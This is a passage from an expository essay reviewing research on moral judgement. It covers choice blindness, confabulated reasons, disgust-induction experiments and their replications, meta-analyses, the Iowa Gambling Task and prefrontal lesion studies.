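In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues created a similar situation in healthy people. They asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Johansson's team named this choice blindness. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) counts at least 60 studies that have since reproduced it, using materials such as jam, investment portfolios and political surveys.

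Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They asked people in a park to complete a two-page survey on a clipboard, rating 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over reversed versions of the same statements. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and stayed behind. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should.

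Of the 160 participants, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, including Israel's conflict with Hamas and whether it is right to hide immigrants the government has decided to deport. The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstanding, the experimenter first restated the answer as a question, for example asking "so you do agree that" large-scale surveillance ought to be permitted.

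Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, counting the few they claimed only afterwards to have noticed. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many of these opinions had been more than lukewarm, since the accepted reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

The researchers also checked whether people who accepted a reversal would return to their original view once they started talking. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged which side each person was arguing for. They agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People also argued more strongly for a reversed answer when it was extreme than when it was moderate.

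People were more likely to notice a reversal if their original answer was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. It isn't clear that firm opinions helped people notice, because reversing an extreme answer also moves it further (a 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes only a 4). Participants who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than others, and age, sex and time spent on the survey made no difference. Politically active people noticed more reversals on the spot when the statements were about current issues rather than general principles. Overall, participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, but this difference is not reliable.

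People who accept a reversal are not always confabulating. Imperfect Cognitions' *Does choice blindness imply ignorance* (2020) summarises an argument for this by Ema Sullivan-Bissett and a co-author. Anna asks for chocolate ice cream, but her mother mishears, praises her choice of vanilla and asks why she chose it. Anna replies that vanilla has a more delicate flavour. She may be mistaken about what she chose, or she may have changed her mind and be giving honest reasons for her new choice. Some participants in the survey may likewise have been persuaded by the reversed statement as they read it. Their arguments might then be the real basis of their new opinion, but they couldn't have produced the old one. The survey therefore shows that many people can argue well for either side of a moral question at a moment's notice, so the fluency of someone's reasons for a view is poor evidence that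 those reasons led them to it.

This fits Haidt's claim that people construct reasons after the fact, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that they begin with an intuition. Hall and colleagues point out that if participants had gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They conclude that argument has a larger role in moral judgement than theories based on feeling allow. Another possibility is that abstract principles and policy questions, unlike the story of Julie and Mark, provoke little gut feeling.

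Vranka and Bahník (2016), in *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices*, used material closer to Haidt's. Their participants judged whether various behaviours were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite of their own answer. Half saw the false answer along with the description, and the other half saw it only after rereading, which should have given their intuition time to return. The researchers predicted that the second group would reject more of the false answers, but found no difference.

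That is weak evidence that a fresh intuition does not protect people from a false answer, because the first group also reread the description and may have had the same intuition. The experiment also does not show that moral intuitions are especially prone to choice blindness, since it did not compare them with other kinds of judgement. Few other studies could help. Of the 60 or so that Vogel lists, 15 are about the attractiveness of faces and only two are about moral judgement.

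### Why people accept a reversed answer

Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues tested this with 41 people who chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds before participants explained their choice. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs. Including the swaps they identified at this stage, participants caught 92%.

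Thirty of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers had explained anything, which suggests they noticed the swaps when they happened rather than only picking out the swapped pairs from memory later. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Grassi and colleagues also found that participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened even at swaps the participants did not report. An earlier pupil study, which Vogel cites, found very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary trials, so the physical evidence is mixed.

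Eight of the ten participants who had not mentioned the swap said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew the choice was not theirs, so they were not confabulating. If many participants in other experiments did the same, people know more about their own choices than those experiments suggest.

This may be less of a problem for the moral survey. Hall and colleagues asked participants increasingly pointed questions afterwards, then showed them the trick and asked whether they had suspected anything like it. Saying yes was an easy way to save face, but the reversals that participants first claimed to have noticed at that point made up only 4% of the total. However, the researchers did not ask everyone to pick out the reversed statements from a list, which is how Grassi and colleagues uncovered most of the swaps that their participants had let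 pass.

Others may accept a reversal because they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a computer version of the faces experiment with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the people who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the figures were 30% and 15%. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the researchers sound inexperienced had a similar but smaller effect, and only at the first swap.

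In the moral survey, participants had even better grounds for trust, because they were looking at ratings they had just made themselves on paper. People misread questions and tick the wrong box much more often than the text on a sheet of paper changes, and those who did correct a reversal usually assumed that the mistake was their own. But trust cannot explain every missed swap, because Vogel found that people miss a substantial share even when the experimenter has warned them to expect swaps and asked them to look for them.

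Forgetting is a less likely explanation for choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were. The researchers later showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points on a ten-point scale, and participants missed about 41% of the alterations. Yet when they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. Most had not forgotten their original answer, and seem not to have checked the false one against it. Still, Vogel cites several studies in which accepting a false answer later changed people's attitudes.

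People may also accept reversals because they have no real opinion to defend. Hall and colleagues resist this explanation, since it would mean that about half of the participants had no real view on the most prominent moral issues in the country. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about one swap in ten at the time, whether or not the material was relevant to them. But a person can care about an issue and still be torn. Someone who has thought about surveillance probably knows that it threatens privacy and that it might prevent an attack, and can argue from either consideration. The survey tested only contested statements of this kind, so it doesn't suggest that people who had just condemned torturing children for fun would defend it.

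### Principles people follow and principles they state

People often justify a moral judgement with a principle. To test whether the principle is the real basis, researchers can build two cases that differ only in one respect. Cushman, Young and Hauser did this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), an online experiment on three principles about harm:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
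- Harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

Participants rated pairs of cases and then explained why they had judged the two differently. All three principles influenced the ratings. In their explanations, people could generally cite the difference between acting and failing to act. They could often cite physical contact too, though some were reluctant to accept that it should matter. Most could not state the principle about means and side effects, which philosophers have used to separate Footbridge from Switch, even though their ratings followed it.

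People can know the basis of one moral judgement and be unaware of the basis of the next. Being able to state a principle does not prove that a person used it, since they could have noticed the difference between the two cases only when asked to explain. Failure to state one is more informative, because someone who consciously applied a principle a minute earlier should be able to say what it was. Such failures are evidence that the judgement was intuitive, but not that it was emotional.

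If people discover that touching the victim made an act seem worse to them, and think that it shouldn't have, they have a reason to reconsider their verdict. They won't see that reason if they wrongly believe they were applying some other principle.

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Ditto looked at whether people choose principles to suit a conclusion. They asked participants whether it would be right to sacrifice one man to save a hundred people. In one version the man was called Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to endorse the sacrifice when the man's name suggested he was white. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

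A further study suggests that liberals did not believe race matters in such a case. When the same people read both versions, liberals showed the bias in the first and then gave the same answer in the second. They apparently thought they were applying a general principle that should not depend on who the victim was. Conservatives were also biased. They were more accepting of a military attack that unintentionally killed civilians when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

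The experiment changed the race of the people to be saved as well as the victim's, and "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white. It is therefore hard to say which detail influenced people's answers, but none of these details is part of the principle they endorsed. Principles still had some influence. In the study where people answered both versions, the bias affected which principle they adopted first, and that principle then shaped their second answer, presumably because they wanted to be consistent.

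In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which professional philosophers and other people read pairs of moral dilemmas. People who read a case like Footbridge first tend to judge a case like Switch more harshly than they otherwise would, and so to treat the two alike. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even though many philosophers settled on their principles years ago. It also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, including the principle that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.

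A philosopher who accepts this principle after reading the cases in one order would probably say that the arguments support it, although the order of the cases is no reason to accept it. As with the detergents, the comparison is between groups, so it does not show which philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order, and many may have held the principle all along.

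In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce the effect of order on philosophers' judgments. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or who claimed expertise on these very questions, were no less affected than the rest. A short pause in a survey allows far less reflection than a year spent writing a paper on the subject, but the philosophers who reported stable opinions or expertise had presumably done some of their reflecting before they took part.

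### How often people are wrong about their reasons

None of these experiments can show how often people confabulate in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. This selection is less damaging because, as they added, they were no better at predicting what would affect people than the participants were at reporting it. Still, they were looking for influences that people would miss. Choice-blindness experiments go further by creating a mistake that would rarely arise otherwise.

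Studies of more ordinary choices have had mixed results. Researchers can ask people how much weight they gave to each feature of the options and compare their answers with the weights that best predict their choices. In an early study of 13 professional stockbrokers, which Vogel describes, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.34. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks criticise much of the research on unconscious influence. One of their objections, according to Vogel, is that researchers often asked about the weights after a long series of judgements instead of after each one.

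Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, identify another problem with earlier studies, which assumed that everyone weighs up all the features of each option. Many people take shortcuts, such as looking at only the most important feature. In their experiments, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features. The researchers used a computer model to work out which features each person had used and how they had combined them. Although participants were asked how they had chosen only at the end, the weights they reported giving the features correlated with the model's at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Between a third and a half of them also correctly identified their whole method, two to three times as many as would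 have done so by guessing.

The researchers then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately saying how that person had chosen. The observers did worse than the people who made the choices. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people who explain themselves correctly have only made a lucky guess from general knowledge. An observer should be able to make the same kind of guess, especially after seeing all the choices.

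The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked people about features listed on the screen, which they knew they were comparing. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to consider, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Someone renting a flat may know how much she cared about the kitchen but not realise that she preferred the flat because she saw it last.

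Moral judgements probably involve both influences that people can report and influences that they can't. A person who condemns a lie may know that the harm it did mattered to them, but not that they would have been more lenient towards a friend. The results for the three principles about harm fit this pattern, since people could usually cite one and usually missed another. A single rate of confabulation for moral judgement would therefore mean little unless we knew which influences the researchers had asked about.

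## Experiments that induce an emotion before a moral judgement

The experiments on stated reasons did not show whether emotion influences moral judgements. To test this, researchers make some people feel an emotion before they judge an act, then compare their judgements with those of people who judge the same act without the induced emotion.

Most of these experiments use an incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. An integral emotion comes from the act itself, as when the story of Julie and Mark's incest revolts someone. Researchers usually use incidental emotions because they can rarely change an integral emotion without also changing what people believe about the act. This makes the emotion's effect easier to isolate, but it tests Haidt's and Greene's accounts less directly, because both mainly concern emotions caused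 by the act itself.

These experiments nearly always induce disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain why in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* Anger usually arises because someone thinks they have been wronged, so an angry person has already made something like a moral judgement. But people feel disgust at rotting meat without thinking anyone has done wrong. If that disgust makes them harsher towards a shoplifter, an earlier moral judgement cannot be the cause.

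### Three claims about disgust

Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2010), in *On disgust and moral judgment*, separated three claims that researchers had often run together. They now usually go by these names:

- Elicitation: wrongdoing makes people feel disgusted.
- Amplification: feeling disgusted makes people judge a wrong act more harshly.
- Moralisation: feeling disgusted makes people judge a neutral act wrong.

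There is some evidence that moral violations elicit disgust, though this would not mean that disgust influences the verdict. In experiments that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift. But the word "disgusting" can also express anger. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, anger was the negative emotion most strongly associated with immorality. People mostly felt disgust at signs of possible infection, even in morally good events, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated immorality from exposure to germs, the association between immorality and disgust largely disappeared.

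### Hypnosis, a dirty desk and a bitter drink

In the first well-known test of amplification, *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised 64 people and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half. The participants then rated six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it, which means the same thing.

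Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who did not remember the instruction. On average, these people rated stories containing their word 73.9 out of 100 for wrongness, and the other stories 64.7. The hypnosis seems to have affected their behaviour too. When assistants asked, "Would you like to take a cookie?", people whose word was "take" took about half as many cookies as people whose word was "often".

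The difference was smaller in a second experiment with 63 people (73.4 against 69.6), and it was statistically significant on one of two tests. The results for individual stories were less consistent than the averages. People found one story, about a student who stole library books, reliably more disgusting when it contained their word (46 against 26), but they rated the theft slightly less wrong.

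The second experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to override their disgust, but the average wrongness rating rose from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob". Others gave no reason and wrote that it just was wrong.

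These explanations are better evidence of confabulation than the interviews about Julie and Mark, because the experimenters had planted the likely cause and the participants had forgotten it. But a rating of 14 is close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so most participants probably saw little or nothing wrong with Dan. The result also comes from only one story in one experiment.

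Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, induced disgust without hypnosis. In four experiments, they released a foul-smelling novelty spray, seated people at a filthy desk, asked them to recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. The smell made people's moral judgements harsher in general, while the other three methods affected only people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

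In a pilot study, the same team had people put an arm into a gooey substance, but this had no effect on their judgements. The team suggested that the goo was too obvious a source of disgust. On this account, people treat a feeling as information about whatever they are considering, unless they can tell that it came from somewhere else. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds no effect can always say that people noticed the source.

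It also fits poorly with the most striking result of the period. In *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a foul-tasting herbal remedy, while they rated the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment. The source of the taste was obvious, yet the people who drank the bitters judged much more harshly. Their average rating was 1.09 standard deviations harsher than the water group's and 1.22 harsher than the punch group's. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. However, only 15 people in the analysis had drunk the bitters, and averages from groups that small can differ a good deal by chance.

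### Repeating the experiments with more people

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the drink study with 11 samples totalling 1,137 people, using stories supplied by the original researchers. The bitters were as unpleasant as intended, and people who drank them rated them 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

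One analysis did find that bitters made people's moral judgements reliably harsher than water did. The difference was under two points on a 100-point scale, and people who drank the pleasant punch were at least as harsh, so disgust is an unlikely explanation. The original study had found its clearest effect among conservatives. In the replication, conservatives who drank punch were harsher than those who drank bitters, although that analysis included only 142 conservatives.

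One weakness of the replication is that 42% of the people whose guesses the researchers could check had at least partly worked out what the study was about, and they may have corrected for the taste. Some of them probably guessed only at the end, when the researchers asked them to rate the drink.

Other large studies have had similar results. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people and found that induced disgust did not make their judgements harsher. Their sensitivity to their own bodily states, which had seemed important in 2008, made no difference either. David and Olatunji used a design close to the hypnosis one, training people to feel disgust at the word "part" and putting the word into stories about wrongdoing, but it did not affect the ratings.

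Researchers have also tested whether feeling clean makes people more lenient. In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated two experiments, each with about 40 people, that had reported effect sizes of -0.60 and -0.85. With 208 and 126 people, they found effect sizes of -0.01 and 0.01. Behaviour seems no easier to change than judgement. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2021) describes three replications with 1,239 people in which disgust had no effect on how ethically they acted.

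The story about Dan suggested that disgust might make an innocent act seem wrong. Jylkkä, Härkönen and Hyönä (2020) tested this more thoroughly in two experiments in Finland, reported in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*. They gave scenarios describing neutral acts to 87 people, then a mixture of neutral and wrong acts to 510. Disgust did not reliably affect the ratings of either kind. Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers also used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The results substantially supported "no effect".

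Schnall's laboratory at the University of Cambridge takes a different view, stating on its *Emotions and Morality* page that other researchers replicated and extended the 2008 finding. Several did report amplification, but often only for certain people or acts. In one study, the sound of vomiting made people harsher only about violations of purity, such as taboo sexual acts. In others, disgust affected only people who were bad at telling their emotions apart or who scored low on mindfulness. Some of these limits may be real. But a researcher who compares enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance, which may be what happened with bodily sensitivity in 2008.

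### Why two meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. The two main meta-analyses of disgust and moral judgement seem to contradict each other.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments with about 5,100 participants. They estimated the amplification effect at 0.11, which would mean that induced disgust explains 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. The effect averaged 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones. This gap suggests publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results.

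They then corrected the published results for this bias. If no studies are missing, the results of small experiments should fall above and below the average about equally often, but too many of the published ones fell above it. A standard procedure estimated that ten studies were missing from below the average, and adding them lowered the estimated effect from 0.17 to -0.01. The procedure is only a rough guide, because small experiments can have larger effects for other reasons, such as a more powerful way of inducing disgust.

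Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 may be too high, because many of the methods also give people something to disapprove of. Someone who watches the *Trainspotting* scene may condemn the drug addict, and someone at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter for putting them there. Either reaction could affect the next judgement even if disgust did not.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, estimated an effect of g = 0.40, nearly four times as large. Because g is d with a small correction for sample size, the two figures are on the same scale, but they come from studies that aren't comparable.

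| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 50 | 101 |
| Unpublished studies | 19 | None |
| Correlational studies | None | 49 |
| Outcomes | Moral judgements, including decisions to punish | Also political and religious attitudes, trust in others, and guilt |
| Overall estimate | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Induced or momentary disgust | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Much of the gap comes from 40 studies of how easily people feel disgusted in general. These averaged 0.54, while the 61 studies of momentary disgust averaged 0.30. The 0.30 average includes at least nine correlational studies, because there were 49 in total and only 40 studies of general disgust sensitivity.

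The selection of studies probably raised the figure further. Salvo and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work up to October 2021. Their list includes the original drink study, but not its replication, the Finnish experiments or the 2016 study by Johnson's team. Those three papers covered 3,146 people, compared with 7,032 in all 61 studies of momentary disgust. Salvo and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but they tested for it by looking for the same lopsided pattern, which is hard to interpret when studies differ this much in what they measured.

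Their breakdown by type of disgust reduces the disagreement between the two analyses. In eight studies, the disgust had no particular target and people judged someone else's behaviour, which is the nearest equivalent to a bad smell in the room. The average effect in these studies was -0.03. When the disgust was directed at other people, the average effect was 0.68. Disgust at a person is hard to separate from disapproval of them, so the 0.68 may partly reflect the problem that Landy and Goodwin found in the *Trainspotting* scene.

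Smells and tastes are still the most likely to have a real effect. They produced the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's analysis, although that analysis came before the drink study failed to replicate. In the most recent test, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Scents of right and wrong*) had 36 Chinese students judge the same six acts three times, two weeks apart, with an open bottle in front of them that smelled of fish, strawberry or nothing.

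The students judged acts of cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberry. But the fish smell made no reliable difference compared with plain water, so the strawberry smell may have softened their judgements. Neither smell reliably affected judgements of impure acts, such as drinking urine, for which most theories of disgust would predict the largest effect.

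Li and colleagues also tested 93 children aged three to six. The four-year-olds judged more harshly with the fish smell than with plain water, but the smell had no detectable effect on the three-year-olds or the five-year-olds. The researchers suggest this pattern reflects how children's understanding of smells and their self-control develop. With only 28 four-year-olds and so many comparisons, chance is at least as good an explanation.

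### People who are easily disgusted

The studies that raised Salvo's estimate use questionnaires to measure disgust sensitivity, a lasting tendency to feel disgusted easily. In one questionnaire, from *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*, people imagine standing next to a stranger whose T-shirt smells strongly of sweat.

People who score high on such questionnaires do tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.47. Including studies of this kind could therefore raise an average.

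The correlation between being easily disgusted and judging harshly is well established, but it does not show that disgust makes people harsh. Landy and Goodwin point out that strictness could instead make people more easily disgusted. Much of what disgusts us in daily life, such as body odour or dog mess on the pavement, is there because someone broke a social rule, and strict people may be quicker to notice it. Political conservatives also tend to be both more easily disgusted and, at least in some circumstances, more punitive, which could produce a correlation by itself.

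Disgust may also have no special role in moral judgement. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza found that sensitivity to many other feelings predicted moral judgements too, and that disgust sensitivity predicted ratings of non-moral qualities, including competence and beauty. Some people may simply react strongly to most things and so give more extreme ratings.

If disgust sensitivity does affect moral judgement, it may do so without the person feeling disgust while judging. Someone who has been easily disgusted since childhood may have learned stricter rules about food and sex, and may now apply them calmly. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring the effects of a passing emotion from those of a lasting trait, citing a lack of evidence that the two are comparable.

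### Disgust at the act itself

Incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the act being judged, has little or no effect on moral judgement. This counts against the idea that people simply consult how they feel and condemn whatever they are judging if they feel bad. It is much weaker evidence about the role of integral emotion, which is the emotion the act itself provokes. People may be good at setting aside unrelated feelings while their reaction to the act still decides their judgement.

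Landy and Goodwin call the incidental disgust experiments arguably the best evidence that emotion helps cause moral judgements, but that evidence now looks weak. They accept that some other reaction, such as anger, could be the main influence. In *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), Landy still treats the question as open and sets out several ways to reconcile the conflicting findings.

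A few studies have looked at disgust at the act being judged. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman wrote dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's verdicts depended more on which option they thought would do the least harm than on whether they felt more disgust at the incest or more sympathy for the victim. This counts against the idea that the strongest feeling decides the verdict, but the evidence is correlational. As with Julie and Mark, people may have adjusted their beliefs about harm to fit a verdict they had already reached.

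Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, varied harm and disgust separately. Their 196 participants read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. In different versions of the story, a doctor had said the illness was extremely contagious or not contagious at all, and Jordan looked normal or was covered in oozing boils. A pilot study had confirmed that the boils made the behaviour seem more disgusting. Contagion accounted for 34% of the variation in how far people treated Jordan's behaviour as a moral issue, and the boils accounted for 0.2%.

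This is fairly direct evidence that disgust at an act need not turn it into a moral issue. It does not show that people judged Jordan without emotion, because they may have been angry at someone who knowingly exposed families to infection, and the researchers asked them to rate harm and disgust but not anger. The researchers also asked whether the behaviour was a moral issue, not how wrong it was, so the boils might have affected how wrong people thought it was without affecting whether they saw it as a moral issue.

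Anger is harder than disgust to study with this design because it can involve a judgement that someone has behaved badly. In one experiment, an irritating noise made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly, but not impurity. Anyone who resented the experimenter for playing the noise had already judged that they were being treated badly, so that judgement, rather than the anger, could explain the result. Integral anger is even harder to test because most details that would make people angrier at Jordan, such as contagion, also give them a better reason to condemn the behaviour. Researchers would need to change the reaction without changing the reasons, which some have tried to do with drugs or by teaching people to reinterpret what upsets them.

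## Evidence from brain injury, brain imaging and drugs

Some brain injuries blunt a person's emotions but leave their intelligence largely intact. If patients with these injuries judge the same acts differently from other people, a weaker emotional reaction to the act itself may be the reason. Studying them therefore tests Haidt's and Greene's claims more closely than exposing people to a bad smell, which provokes disgust unrelated to the act.

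In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio based a general theory of decision-making on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients could reason well and knew social rules, yet they made poor decisions.

### Bodily signals and a card game

Damasio proposed that these patients lacked somatic markers, emotional signals that experience has attached to possible outcomes. Someone who once nearly went bankrupt over a loan may feel uneasy at the thought of another, even before working out the interest. According to the theory, the signal comes from the body or from the brain's representation of a bodily state, and it can influence a choice without the person noticing.

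To test this, Damasio's group developed the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but occasional large penalties mean that players lose an average of $250 per ten cards. The other two decks pay only $50 a card, but their penalties are smaller, so players gain an average of $250 per ten cards. Players have to discover this as they go. While they play, electrodes measure their skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes them sweat slightly.

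In 1997 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that, before healthy players of the Iowa Gambling Task could say which decks were good, they sweated more when about to choose from a bad deck and began to prefer the good ones. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), the researchers put the average player's first hunch at about the 50th card and full understanding at about the 80th. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage didn't sweat in anticipation, and they kept choosing badly.

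The experimenters had measured players' knowledge by asking them to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than such broad questions would reveal. They put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck, estimated its payoffs and named the one they would choose if they could use only one. From the 20th card onwards, most of the second group could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also report knowledge that justified the choice, and players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

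Bechara and colleagues replied that their theory is about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what the person knows. Several of their patients had worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them, and showed no anticipatory sweating. These patients are a striking example of people who know what is better and don't do it. The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does not support the more famous claim that the body responds before the person knows anything.

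Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, so bodily signals could still have come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both knowledge and skin conductance in 32 people. Most knew enough to choose well by about the 40th card. Before they had this knowledge, they did not reliably prefer the good decks, and their skin conductance before a choice did not distinguish good decks from bad. Fernie and Tunney add that the early difference in skin conductance was not statistically significant in the 1997 study either.

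In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined eight studies and found a small difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks (a correlation of 0.10), though they thought publication bias likely. Across 15 studies, people who sweated more in anticipation also played better (a correlation of 0.22). This need not mean that the signals guided their choices, because people who are absorbed in a task tend to sweat more and probably also play better. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis‑Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) point out that researchers usually average each player's responses over the whole game. To test the theory, researchers need to know whether a player's response before a particular card predicts that choice.

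Emotion could also guide decisions without involving the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that emotions do not depend on feedback from the body. The weak results for sweating therefore count more against Damasio's mechanism than against the idea that emotion guides decisions. Choosing cards is also not a moral judgement, so the patients' answers to moral questions are more relevant here.

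### Patients who approve of more sacrifices

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses. The study compared the six with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

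Everyone read 50 scenarios. The patients answered normally on the 18 that had no moral content and on 11 "impersonal" ones such as Switch. They differed on the 13 of the 21 "personal" scenarios that presented a real case for doing harm, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. On each of these 13, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group approved of the harm. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients.

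The other eight personal scenarios offered no such justification. In one, a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all eight, as nearly everyone else did. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew. A rule against harming people is enough to decide the case of the abandoned baby. But when harming one person would save several, that rule conflicts with the aim of saving as many as possible, and the patients lacked the feeling that usually helps people resolve the conflict.

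This is better evidence for emotion than any of the disgust experiments, but it supports only a limited claim. People outside the study had rated the acts in the eight scenarios just as emotional as those in the 13. If patients with little guilt or empathy still condemn such acts, then some moral judgements, even about shocking behaviour, do not require a normal emotional reaction.

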